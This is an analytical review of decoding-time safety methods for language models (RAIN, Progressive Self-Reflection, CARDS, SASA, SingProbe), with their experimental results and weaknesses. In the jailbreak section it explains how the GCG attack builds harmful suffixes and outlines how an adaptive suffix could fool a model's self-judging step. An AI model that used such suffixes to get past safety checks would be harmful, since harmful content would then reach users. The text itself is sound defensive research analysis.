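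Ko and colleagues used Llama-2-7b to generate 25 continuations for each of a set of prompts selected to provoke toxic text, and recorded the most toxic continuation for each prompt. SASA reduced the average toxicity of the recorded continuations from 0.87 to 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1. A comparable method with a separate reward model reached 0.48. Jigsaw supplied the training comments and also helped to build the tool that measured toxicity, so SASA may have learned a definition close to the one used in the test. SASA increased generation time from 2.9 to 3.1 hours and memory use from 15.5 to 17.3 gigabytes. The method with the reward model took 5.6 hours, though Ko and colleagues had not optimised either program.

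SASA steers the choice of tokens without rewinding, but its margin could also serve as the score at a checkpoint. SingProbe, which Ant Group's Sing Team AI Security Lab introduced in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), produces such a score after every token. Its probe takes activations from an early, a middle and a late layer and outputs one score for how unsafe the answer is so far, another for the risk of invented facts, and eight for the type of request. The team trained versions for 29 open models, using publicly available safety datasets and synthetic examples whose labels other language models had checked.

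SingProbe increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5% on Ling-3.0-flash. Using only the last layer reduced accuracy on response safety very slightly, so that layer already held most of the information. The quality of the underlying model mattered more than the choice of layers. For answers the models wrote themselves, the team compared each of four detectors with the majority vote of the other three. SingProbe agreed least with the others on the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, but on Ling-3.0-flash it had the best average F1, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms.

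A probe is only partly self-evaluation because it reads the activations of the model that is writing but takes its definition of harm from whoever labelled the training data. Changing that definition requires new labels, whereas changing it in RAIN requires only a new prompt.

| Method | Input | Output | Extra cost | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIN | Conversation so far and two options | −1, 0 or +1 | Two questions per verdict | None |
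| Progressive Self-Reflection | Text so far in a sentence to complete | Probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" | One short question every 32 tokens | None for the verdict |
| Alignment-Enhanced Decoding | Answer so far, with and without the prompt | Changed token scores | 1.04 times the time per token | Harmless prompts only |
| SASA | Last-token activations for each likely next token | A margin that changes the token scores | 3.1 hours instead of 2.9 | About two million rated comments |
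| SingProbe | Activations from three layers | Risk scores after every token | Under 0.5% more time between tokens | Whole answers labelled safe or unsafe |

### Why unfinished text is hard to judge

An answer can begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. "Locks of this type have five pins" could introduce a lesson for apprentice locksmiths or instructions for a burglar. An answer can also look harmful at first, as when it begins "The pamphlet claimed that immigrants bring disease" and then gives the medical evidence against the claim. A judge can therefore describe an unfinished answer correctly and still be wrong about the finished one.

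Training data makes the problem worse, because most datasets label only whole answers. SASA's classifier, for example, learned from complete comments but has to judge unfinished sentences. If a probe's training data gives every token the label of the whole answer, the harmless opening of a harmful answer gets labeled harmful too, and the probe learns to raise false alarms.

*SingProbe Technical Report* describes a way to reduce this problem by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe currently rates as riskiest. In a harmful answer, these tend to be the harmful tokens, so the opening has little influence. In a harmless answer, they are the probe's false alarms, which training then corrects. Early in training, the probe rates all tokens nearly the same, so they count about equally.

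The team measured how well the scores located harm within answers, using the probability that a randomly chosen harmful token scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This probability was 0.923 with equal weights and 0.948 with the new weights. The team's reimplementation of a similar weighting, which Anthropic had developed for its own classifiers, also reached 0.948. The benefit therefore seems to come from weighting the risky tokens at all, and the team's adjustment for early training added almost nothing.

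Ordinary tests can miss this weakness because most harmful answers in existing datasets become harmful almost at once, so a classifier could do well by reacting to the request and ignoring the answer. The SingProbe team built the SingStreamBench benchmark to test whether a classifier judges the answer itself. Some items pair a dangerous request with a safe refusal. Others put background information or a disclaimer before the harmful part, or hide one dangerous question among several harmless ones. A language model labelled each answer sentence by sentence, using all the text up to that point, and marked where it first became unsafe. People then checked a core set of 210 items.

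On this core set, SingProbe scored 0.992 at telling harmful answers from harmless ones and 0.960 at locating the harmful tokens. Four versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate safety model that also monitors text as it appears, scored 0.959 to 0.967 on the first task and 0.868 to 0.890 on the second. Both were better at recognising that an answer was harmful than at finding where the harm began, and a rewinding decoder needs to find that point. SingProbe's developers also designed the benchmark, so an independent test could show a smaller lead.

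The benchmark seems to leave out the pamphlet example. It requires every opening of a safe answer to be safe too, so an answer that looks harmful until its second sentence would not qualify.

### The expected score of the finished answer

A rewinding decoder has to decide whether a text is worth continuing, and that depends on what is likely to follow. The value function expresses this as the expected final score given the text so far:

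V(text so far) = sum over all continuations of p(continuation | text so far) · r(finished text)

Here p is the probability that the model writes a particular continuation, and r is the score of the finished text. The score of the fragment is r(text so far), which treats the fragment as if it were the whole answer.

Suppose finished answers score +1 if harmless and −1 if harmful. The sentence about locks is harmless by itself, so a perfect judge scores the fragment +1, but if half of the model's continuations are instructions for burglars, the fragment's value is 0. The sentence about the pamphlet might score −1, but if nine continuations in ten refute the claim, its value is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. A decoder that uses fragment scores keeps the first text and discards the second, although the second is much more likely to lead to a harmless answer.

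The value function also has to be consistent from one step to the next, so the value of a text must equal the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Fragment scores needn't satisfy this. A judge may score a text +1 and then score every continuation −1, in which case the first score was useless as a forecast.

The probabilities in the formula depend on how the decoder continues the text, and the usual definition assumes ordinary sampling. A decoder that can search and rewind may avoid the burglar's half of the continuations, so for that decoder the sentence about locks has a value above 0. A value that assumes ordinary sampling is therefore often too low for text that a rewinding decoder could still complete well.

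RAIN defines a segment's value as the average score the model gives to texts that begin with that segment. This average is only a rough substitute for the value function, because most of those texts are also unfinished, and because it depends on which texts the search explores most, which can differ a good deal from what the model would write by itself.

A direct way to estimate the value function is to have the model finish the text several times, score each result and average the scores. With eight continuations at each of 20 checkpoints, a single answer would require 160 extra completions. It takes less compute to find points in the text where the fragment's own score is already close to the value.

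### Cutting the text where the model is unsure

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, propose choosing those points by the model's uncertainty. (They are a different group from the one behind RAIN.) Their method, CARDS, relies on an earlier observation that models are usually confident in the middle of a unit of meaning and less so at the first token of the next one. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

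H = −sum over all tokens of p(token) · log p(token)

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. CARDS ends a segment just before a token whose entropy reaches a threshold, which was 3 for LLaMA 7B and 2 for Mistral 7B. With natural logarithms, these thresholds correspond to an even choice among about 20 tokens and about seven tokens, respectively. Decoding already produces the probabilities, so deciding where to end a segment takes almost no extra computation. The researchers recommend a threshold that divides an answer into five to ten segments, and they also limit segment length, for example to 32 tokens.

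A separate reward model then scores the prompt and the answer up to the cut. CARDS keeps the segment if the score reaches a target. If the score falls short, the chance of keeping the segment shrinks as the gap grows, and is about 24% at one point below the target in the setting used in the experiments. Otherwise, CARDS discards the segment and draws another, in effect rewinding by one segment. The target rises as the answer gets longer, because longer texts tend to receive higher rewards.

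Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether entropy-based cuts make fragments easier to score. Using LLaMA 7B and HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two answers, they compared how accurately different methods scored fragments of these answers. A reward model with entropy-based cuts was the most accurate at the lengths tested and came closest to the accuracy of scoring whole answers. It did better than self-reward, the kind of self-evaluation that RAIN uses, and a score that Qiu and colleagues had derived from the probabilities of a preference-trained model.

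Li, Wang and colleagues conclude from this that accuracy depends mainly on where the text is cut and less on how the score is calculated. The comparison doesn't really establish that, because RAIN and the method of Qiu and colleagues normally use fixed-length segments, so the best-performing combination differed from theirs in both cuts and scoring. Self-reward with entropy-based cuts would be the most informative comparison for a method like RAIN. The choice of model also put self-reward at a disadvantage, because LLaMA 7B was barely better than chance at judging harm in RAIN's own experiments. People choosing between answers in HH-RLHF considered helpfulness as well as harm, but RAIN's usual question leaves out helpfulness.

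Some evidence concerns the cuts alone. To process several answers at once, the CARDS program ends all their current segments together, based on their average entropy, so the cuts fit each answer less well. With Mistral 7B, going from one answer at a time to four lowered the average reward from 12.17 to 9.74. GPT-4's ratings of the same method, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 7.66 to 7.48. Poorly placed cuts made it harder to obtain a high reward, but the answers were not much worse by GPT-4's ratings.

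The researchers suggest that at well-chosen cuts the reward model approximates the value function. They found that the rewards of fragments correlate strongly with those of whole answers. But some correlation is inevitable because each whole answer contains its fragment, and a score can rank fragments well without equaling the expected final reward. A cut after the sentence about locks also falls at a natural boundary, yet you can't tell from the text before it which way the answer will go.

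### Predicting harm from a harmless opening

The SingProbe team tested this kind of prediction on 500 pairs of a request and the opening of an answer, 350 from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones. All the openings were labeled as still harmless. The team recorded the probe's score at the last token of each opening, had Ling-3.0-flash continue it eight times, and used a separate safety model to judge the results.

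Openings with higher scores led to unsafe continuations more often. In the group with the lowest scores, about 2% of continuations were unsafe, compared with 43% in the highest group and 12% overall. The activations therefore contained information about what might come next, even though the probe had learned from labels on existing text. But because 57% of continuations in the highest group were safe, a decoder that rewound at every such score would usually discard an opening that ordinary sampling would have finished safely.

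The score may also reflect the request more than the opening. Activations at the end of an opening depend on the user's question as well as the opening itself, and dangerous questions lead to more harmful answers. Since the 500 pairs included both dangerous and harmless requests, a probe that detected only the type of request could have produced some of the same pattern. Such a probe would still be useful for deciding how closely to monitor an answer, but it would not help a search choose between two openings for the same request.

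A second experiment came closer to that choice. The team selected 16 pairs for which three to five of the eight continuations had been unsafe. From each pair they generated 24 different continuations of 64 tokens, making 384 branches, and recorded the probe's score at the end of each branch. They then continued every branch eight times and calculated what would have happened if a decoder had dropped the highest-scoring branches. The table compares this with dropping branches at random and with an ideal choice based on the actual results.

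| Share of branches dropped | Unsafe, random choice | Unsafe, highest SingProbe scores dropped | Unsafe, ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 76% | 53% | 53% |
| 90% | about 76% | about 22% | near 0% |

The starting rate of 76% is higher than the 38% to 63% expected from selecting pairs with three to five unsafe continuations out of eight. One possible reason is that the 24 continuations had to be different, so a standard refusal that the model repeated would have counted only once.

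Matching the ideal choice at 50% is a modest achievement, because the outcome of the removed branches was practically settled after 64 tokens. The unsafe rate was 76% overall and 53% in the half that remained, so it must have been about 99% in the half that the probe removed. Many of those branches may already have contained harmful text, since this experiment, unlike the first, did not require the text to be harmless when the probe scored it. It therefore tested detection as well as prediction. The probe was less accurate among the remaining branches, where the outcome was less certain. After it had removed 90% of the branches, about one continuation in five was still unsafe, whereas the ideal choice would have left almost no unsafe continuations.

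## What the RAIN experiments found

Li and colleagues tested RAIN in 2023 on open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. They mainly tested harmlessness, but also resistance to optimised jailbreaks, truthfulness and a task involving the sentiment of film reviews. The results depended heavily on model size. RAIN removed most of the harmful answers at around 30 billion parameters but few at 7 billion.

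### Harmless answers to sensitive questions

The harmlessness test used questions from Anthropic's HH dataset that might draw out a harmful answer. One was "What would be a good way to total a car?" With ordinary decoding, the model listed things to crash into. With RAIN, it warned about the financial and legal consequences and advised the user to consult a professional. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

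Li and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling with 500 answers per prompt and the model itself as judge. The table gives the share of harmless answers.

| Decoding method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 64.4% | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| Best of 500, chosen by the model | 64.4% | 81.7% | 88.1% |
| RAIN | 69.3% | 86.6% | 97.0% |

The smallest test set that could produce all these percentages has 202 prompts. If the test was that size, RAIN cut the number of harmful answers from 36 to 6 for LLaMA 30B, which is far too large a drop to be chance. For LLaMA 7B, it cut them from 72 to 62, which might be chance.

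Despite its extra computation, best-of-500 sampling improved LLaMA 30B by only six points, compared with 15 for RAIN. Li and colleagues suggest that the space of possible answers is too large to search at random, but that doesn't fit LLaMA 30B very well, because about four in five of its ordinary answers were already harmless. The scoring may have been a bigger obstacle. A single verdict can only be −1, 0 or +1, so hundreds of the 500 answers could tie for the top score. RAIN ranks answers more finely because it averages many verdicts on related texts.

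A decoder could make every answer harmless by refusing every request, so Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate helpfulness. RAIN made the smaller models slightly less helpful, and the loss shrank as the models grew. With GPT-neo, at 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, RAIN did about as well as ordinary decoding. Li and colleagues left Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, out of this test because its score was already close to the maximum.

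To check GPT-4's verdicts, ten people from outside the research team rated answers by LLaMA-2 13B in shuffled order. They rated 89.5% of the ordinary answers and 96.6% of RAIN's as harmless. GPT-4's figures were slightly higher, at 91.1% and 98.3%, but the improvement was almost the same. Similar totals do not prove that GPT-4 and the raters judged the same answers harmful. The study also required only one rater per answer, and single ratings can't be used to measure how often people would have disagreed with each other.

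### Optimised attacks

For the jailbreak test, Li and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues published earlier in 2023. GCG adds a suffix of mostly meaningless tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly changes those tokens to make a harmful answer more likely. It chooses the changes using a model's gradients, which show how each token affects the output, so the attacker needs access to the weights of at least one model.

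The requests came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. In the white-box attack, GCG optimised a separate suffix for each model and request. In the transfer attack, it optimised one suffix for many requests on Vicuna 7B and 13B together, and the researchers then used that suffix on all three Vicuna models. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack and decoding method | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 33B |
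|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, ordinary decoding | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| White-box, RAIN | 72% | 38% | 19% |
| Transfer, ordinary decoding | 80% | 79% | 34% |
| Transfer, RAIN | 55% | 32% | 10% |

RAIN stopped about a sixth of the successful white-box attacks on the 7B model, just over half on the 13B and four-fifths on the 33B. The transfer results follow the same order, but only the 33B result tests transfer, because GCG built the suffix on the 7B and 13B models. That also explains why the suffix worked much less often on Vicuna 33B even with ordinary decoding.

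All these suffixes targeted ordinary decoding. The white-box attacker knew the model's weights but did not try to get past RAIN, and Li and colleagues limited the optimisation to 100 steps to save time. They say in a footnote that they "do not claim robustness against adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

RAIN uses the same model to write and judge answers, and the attacker's suffix is part of the input both times. An adaptive attacker could therefore optimise a suffix to make the model write the harmful answer and then choose "harmless" when judging it. The second goal is harder because RAIN swaps the labels, so the suffix would have to work in both orders. The search also samples several openings, so a suffix that produces one particular harmful opening may not be enough. Li and colleagues did not test whether such a suffix can succeed. The 19% for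 Vicuna 33B is the success rate of an attacker who does not know about RAIN, and one who does could well succeed more often.

### Truthfulness and the comparison with training

On TruthfulQA, RAIN raised the score of LLaMA-2-chat 13B from 68.5% to 72.8%. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-3 models to judge whether the answers were truthful and informative. The gain is smaller than the largest harmlessness gains, but it shows that RAIN can improve a model that has already been through alignment training.

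The task also differs in the knowledge that self-evaluation requires. In one example, when asked whether all mammals are vertebrates, the model answered no with ordinary decoding, giving the platypus as an animal without a backbone, but answered yes with RAIN. The model evidently had the correct fact available and could prefer it when prompted to check. If a model hasn't learned the fact, it has no basis for judging whether an answer is truthful.

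Li and colleagues also trained LLaMA 30B with RLHF and with RLAIF, and compared the results with RAIN on the original model. In GPT-4's evaluation, RAIN's answers were about as harmless as those of the trained models, or slightly more so. The researchers concede that the comparison "might be unfair" because RLHF needs human labels and RLAIF needs a set of prompts, while RAIN needs neither. It is also unfair to the trained models, because RAIN uses more computation for every answer.

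The comparison measured only harmlessness, although RLHF normally aims at helpfulness too. The result also depends on how well the researchers trained the models, and a developer with more data and more attempts could probably have produced stronger ones. The results suggest that RAIN can match a modest training run on harmlessness.

### How accurate the judge was

The gains from RAIN should depend on how often the model's verdicts are right. Li and colleagues measured this for seven models:

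| Parameters | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 52% | 52% |
| 13 billion | 60% | 61% |
| 30 billion | 81% | not tested |
| 65 or 70 billion | 84% | 98% |

They note that all of these are better than random guessing, though at 7 billion parameters the difference is only two points.

A simple calculation shows how much a judge of a given accuracy could achieve without any tree search. Suppose that a program draws complete answers and keeps those the judge calls harmless. Suppose also that the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers and that its errors are independent. If h is the share of harmless answers before filtering and a is the judge's accuracy, the share afterwards is

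h · a ÷ (h · a + (1 − h) · (1 − a))

Out of 1,000 ordinary answers from LLaMA 30B, 822 are harmless and 178 are harmful. A judge with 81% accuracy accepts 666 of the harmless answers and 34 of the harmful ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are harmless. For LLaMA 7B, a judge with 52% accuracy accepts 335 harmless and 171 harmful answers, so 66% of the accepted answers are harmless. For LLaMA-2 7B, 82% of the accepted answers are harmless.

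RAIN's measured results were 97.0%, 69.3% and 86.6%, two to four points above these estimates. One would therefore expect a much simpler procedure with an equally accurate judge to achieve most of what RAIN did with LLaMA 30B.

But when Li and colleagues tried best-of-500 sampling, which is close to that simpler procedure, LLaMA 30B reached only 88.1%, probably because the assumption of independence is wrong. Harmful answers cluster on certain prompts, and a judge that misclassifies one answer to a prompt is likely to misclassify similar ones. In the extreme case, if a model always answered 18% of the prompts harmfully and never the others, no filter could improve its score, however good the judge. RAIN searches segment by segment, so it can find openings that rarely occur among complete samples, which may be why it did better on the difficult prompts.

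For LLaMA-2 13B, the gap between the calculated and actual results is wider. GPT-4 rated 91.1% of the model's ordinary answers harmless, so filtering them once with a 61% accurate judge should raise the share to 94%. RAIN reached 98.3%, which a single filter could match only with an 85% accurate judge. Averaging several verdicts helps, since a majority of nine independent verdicts, each 61% accurate, would be right 75% of the time. But RAIN's verdicts are not independent, because they come from one model evaluating overlapping texts. Either the search itself contributed substantially, or the 61% figure understates how well the model judges the texts it evaluates during RAIN.

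The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe them only as accuracy "on the HH dataset, evaluated by GPT-4". They do not say whether the models judged their own answers, answers from the dataset or the unfinished text that RAIN has to judge. They also do not report separate error rates for harmful and harmless texts.

This matters because harmless answers are much more common. If the test used LLaMA 30B's own answers, a judge that called everything harmless would have been right 82% of the time, slightly more than the 81% measured. Two judges with the same accuracy could then be very different:

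| | Harmless answers approved | Harmful answers caught | Accuracy | Harmless share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 81% | 81% | 81% | 95% |
| Judge B | 98.5% | none | 81% | 82% |

Judge B is useless for safety, but its accuracy alone would not show this. It would score 49% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. The 98% for LLaMA-2 70B would likewise mean little if nearly all the texts were harmless.

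The other experiments suggest that LLaMA 30B was not like judge B. In best-of-500 sampling, its verdicts alone determined which answer was chosen, and the share of harmless answers rose by six percentage points. A judge that approved of every harmful answer could not have produced that gain. The harmlessness results are therefore better evidence of the judge's quality than the accuracy figure.

The two 7B models' ordinary answers were 64.4% and 81.2% harmless, but both models scored 52% as judges. If the test had used their own answers, they would have scored much higher by calling every answer harmless. A score near 50% could be explained by the models usually choosing the same letter, regardless of what it stood for. In that case, most of RAIN's scores would have been 0.

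Yet RAIN improved both models by about five points. If that was not chance, some of the gain may have come from the search procedure rather than the verdicts. When the verdicts carry no information, RAIN tends to emit the most probable of the sampled segments, which could produce safer text than ordinary sampling. Running RAIN with random verdicts would show how much of the gain depends on self-evaluation, but Li and colleagues did not run this control.

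### A rerun on two 7B models

Li, Wang and colleagues reran RAIN as a baseline for CARDS, their method that cuts segments where the model is uncertain. They used a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B and the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. GPT-4o used Meta's usage policy to judge the answers to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. For prompts from the HH dataset, a reward model scored the answers and GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 10.

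| Measure | LLaMA 7B, ordinary | LLaMA 7B, RAIN | Mistral 7B, ordinary | Mistral 7B, RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, AdvBench | 100% | 95% | 71% | 68% |
| Attack success rate, SafeRLHF | 96% | 95% | 85% | 89% |
| Reward score, HH | 5.80 | 7.56 | 5.05 | 7.64 |
| GPT-4 rating, HH | 5.26 | 5.84 | 7.05 | 7.30 |

RAIN barely reduced the rate of harmful answers, and on SafeRLHF it slightly increased Mistral's. The other methods in the comparison did little better. None of them, including two that train the model on human preferences, brought LLaMA 7B's rate below 93% on AdvBench, and the lowest rate for Mistral was 63%, with CARDS.

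Reward scores rose a great deal with RAIN, but they are weak evidence of safety, partly because longer answers tend to score higher. In an example from Li, Wang and colleagues, "Should you lease or buy a car?", ordinary decoding gave a short answer that scored 4.5, while RAIN gave a longer and rather repetitive one that scored 7.9. The scores also depend on the reward model. When Li, Wang and colleagues scored Mistral's answers with the reward model meant for LLaMA, RAIN averaged 5.27, lower than the 6.05 for ordinary decoding.

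The rewards also raise a doubt about how the researchers ran RAIN. Its scores were almost identical to those of best-of-20 sampling, which picked answers with the reward model itself and reached 7.65 for LLaMA and 7.61 for Mistral. It would be surprising if a 7B model evaluating its own answers, without access to the reward, did just as well. The rerun may have used the reward model as RAIN's judge, but this is a guess because the paper lists detailed settings for CARDS and none for RAIN.

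Model size is the most likely reason for the poor safety results. Both models have 7 billion parameters, the size at which Li and colleagues found self-evaluation close to chance. Mistral's improvement from 29% to 32% harmless answers on AdvBench corresponds to a judge with 54% accuracy under the filter calculation above. LLaMA 7B gave a harmless answer to at most two of the 520 requests under ordinary decoding, and even a perfect judge can only select a harmless continuation if the model generates one.

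Model size probably doesn't fully explain the smaller improvement in the rerun. In the original experiments, RAIN lowered the success rate of the transfer attack on Vicuna 7B by 25 points, much more than in the rerun. The models that did well in the test by Phan and colleagues were also about as small, though their task was easier, so parameter count is only a rough guide to how well a model judges text. The rerun also used different requests and a different judge. Since Li, Wang and colleagues did not try RAIN on a larger model, their results neither confirm nor contradict the 97% for LLaMA 30B, but they show that a developer with a small model should not expect a similar improvement.

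### How long RAIN takes

With LLaMA 30B on the HH dataset, RAIN took on average four times as long as ordinary decoding. That is surprisingly little for a method that may evaluate itself hundreds of times per answer, and it is possible partly because a program can generate all the candidate segments in parallel. For five-token segments, a pass then takes about six model steps, five to write the candidates and one to judge them, while ordinary decoding takes five. On this rough estimate, 10 passes per segment would take 12 times as long as ordinary decoding and 20 passes would take 24 times as long, so the measured average allows only about three passes. The searches in this experiment must usually have ended early, unless the segments were much longer.

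Li and colleagues also report that RAIN adds proportionally less computation to ordinary decoding when the model is larger and safer. This fits the stopping rule, because a model can finish each search quickly if its first proposals are harmless and it rates them as harmless. Weak models also gain less from RAIN.

*DIESEL* (2024), which introduces a method that steers decoding with a small sentence-embedding model, reports a much greater slowdown for RAIN than Li and colleagues did. RAIN took 20 times as long as ordinary decoding with Llama 3, nearly 9 times as long with Mistral and almost 23 times as long with Vicuna, while DIESEL took between 1.3 and 2 times as long. The paper attributes the difference to its use of conversational models, saying that Li and colleagues tested RAIN on models without chat training. That is true of LLaMA 30B, but they also ran RAIN on Vicuna, and a safer model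 should need fewer passes. Different limits on the number of passes could explain the gap equally well, since two of the three figures for RAIN lie within the range estimated above for 10 to 20 passes.

Methods that only check for harm take far less time than RAIN. *SafeDecoding* (2024) tested Self-Examination, in which a model checks its own finished answer, and found that it took 1.18 times as long as ordinary decoding with Vicuna and 1.45 times as long with Llama 2. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026), decoding with a check along the way took 1.12 to 1.48 times as long as ordinary decoding, depending on the settings. Most of RAIN's extra time therefore seems to go into generating and comparing alternatives. A decoder could avoid this work by searching only after a check has found a problem.

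## Checking at intervals and returning to the last safe point

Phan and colleagues built Progressive Self-Reflection without a search tree. The model writes a single answer, and the program repeats four steps:

1. Let the model write 32 tokens.
2. Get the model's verdict on the text so far from the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful".
3. If the verdict is "harmless", mark this position as safe and continue.
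4. If the verdict is "harmful", delete the text back to the last safe position, or to the start of the answer if there is none. Then generate again from there, or insert a safe fallback such as a refusal.

If no check fails, the answer is the same as under ordinary decoding, and the checks are the only extra cost.

The fourth step leaves open what changes after a rewind. Phan and colleagues used greedy decoding in their experiments, and a frozen model that always picks the most likely token will write the same 32 tokens again if it continues from the same text, so something else must have changed. The program may have inserted a refusal or kept the question about harm in the model's context while the model wrote the replacement. The paper mentions both ideas but does not specify which one produced the results.

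### What each further check adds

Phan and colleagues ran the method with between one and eight checks, and with checks continuing to the end of the answer. The table shows the share of prompts from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, that led to a harmful answer.

| Model | No checks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | To the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (only pre-trained) | 89.4% | 14.0% | 10.1% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
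| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.5% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 7.3% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 34.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 37.9% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

The paper's abstract mixes two of these settings. Its 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes from checking to the end, while its 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from using eight checks.

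In every model, the first check accounts for about 90% or more of the total improvement. Checking to the end of the answer instead of stopping after eight checks removes less than one additional percentage point, although eight checks cover only the first 256 tokens of answers that could run to 512.

A single check is probably so effective because of the type of attack. Phan and colleagues describe HEx-PHI as a test with injected harmful openings, so the harm starts with the first tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to only 0.8% of the requests in AdvBench, which have no such opening. If the program treats the injected opening as part of the answer, a failed first check deletes it, leaving the model with a plain request of the kind it nearly always refuses. Only later checks would catch an answer that turned harmful after 200 tokens, and HEx-PHI may contain few such answers.

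Further checks also help little if the model keeps making the same mistake. On AdvBench, the pre-trained Llama model gave harmful answers 96.2% of the time without checks and 16.8% with one check, but the rate never fell below 16.1% with more checks. Some of the remaining violations are not clear failures. Another test set, MaliciousInstructions, includes questions about using tax shelters to reduce taxable income and about cannabis edibles, and GPT-4o answered both when Phan and colleagues tried them.

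Checking did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. When checks continued to the end of the response, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 79.8% to 80.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 60.8% to 61.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The largest loss was 1.6 points, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues attribute such differences to chance. But mathematics problems and chat summaries rarely resemble harmful text, so they are a weak test for false alarms. A better test would use legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, such as how much of a medicine is dangerous.

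### Predicting how many checks a prompt needs

Most prompts are harmless, so checking every answer to the end wastes computation. To avoid this, Phan and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to predict the number of checks from the model's internal representation of the prompt. To make the training data, they ran the method on harmful prompts with a check every 32 tokens and recorded how many checks it took to get a "harmful" verdict. They set the target to zero for harmless prompts.

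They measured run time on SamSum, a set of harmless chat conversations to summarise, and safety on AdvBench requests with the first ten tokens of a harmful answer filled in. The network was not trained on this attack. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the network reduced the attack success rate to 8%, and the SamSum run took about 4,000 seconds. A single fixed check reduced the rate to 10% and took 4,822 seconds. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the network reduced the rate to below 3%, and the run took 2,752 seconds. Two fixed checks were about as safe but took nearly 4,220 seconds.

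The network is both faster and safer than a single check because it can assign no checks to harmless prompts and many to harmful ones. The time savings come from the harmless prompts, so a service that received many attacks would save less time. The network also creates a new weak point, because a harmful prompt misclassified as harmless may get no check at all.

If checks are too far apart, a harmful passage can get through before the next one, but checking very often takes too much time. In a later search over intervals from 1 to 256 tokens, checking every 16 tokens gave a better balance of safety and speed than the 32-token interval used in the main experiments.

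### Comparison with separate safety classifiers

A developer could instead have a separate classifier model check the answers. Phan and colleagues compared their method with six such classifiers on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The strongest was NemoGuard, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | No defence | NemoGuard | Progressive Self-Reflection, checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 34.9% | 9.4% | 7.9% |
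| Trivial Jailbreak | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MaliciousInstructions | 8.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 13.0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| StrongReject | 7.2% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 11.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |

NemoGuard did better than self-reflection on three tests, worse on two, and tied on one, though the paper's text reverses this result. On a further eight automated jailbreak methods, each did better on three and two were tied. Self-reflection was therefore about as good as the best separate classifier, but it was weak against some encoded requests and language games.

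Its clearer advantage is lower memory use, since NemoGuard adds 8 billion parameters to a 14-billion-parameter model. Phan and colleagues also cite their method's ability to interrupt a harmful answer early, whereas the classifiers in their comparison checked finished answers. But a separate classifier can also work during generation. *SentGuard* (2026) describes one that checks after each sentence and stops the answer as soon as a check finds it unsafe. Compared with waiting for the full answer, this saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer, depending on the benchmark. However, stopping leaves the user with an incomplete answer, while rewinding can still lead to a complete one.

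### How far back to go

Progressive Self-Reflection goes back one checkpoint after a failed check. It cannot undo earlier text that has already passed a check, even if nearly every continuation of that text is harmful.

Suppose a model starts its answer with opening A or opening B, each with probability 0.5, and the judge never makes a mistake. Both openings are harmless in themselves, but 90% of A's continuations are harmful, compared with 10% of B's.

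One procedure is to sample whole answers until one is harmless. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin an answer with A or B, and its continuation is harmless 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. A single draw then produces a harmless answer beginning with A with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and one beginning with B with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Half of all draws are accepted, and 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 10% of the accepted answers begin with A. This procedure conditions the model's distribution on safety, which means that harmless answers keep their probabilities relative to one another.

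The other procedure rewinds only to the end of the opening. The model then keeps whichever opening it wrote first, so 50% of the answers begin with A. After A, the model needs ten tries on average to find a harmless continuation, compared with 1.1 after B.

| | Reject whole answers | Rewind to the end of the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that start with A | 10% | 50% |
| Average tries | 2 whole answers | 10 continuations after A, 1.1 after B |

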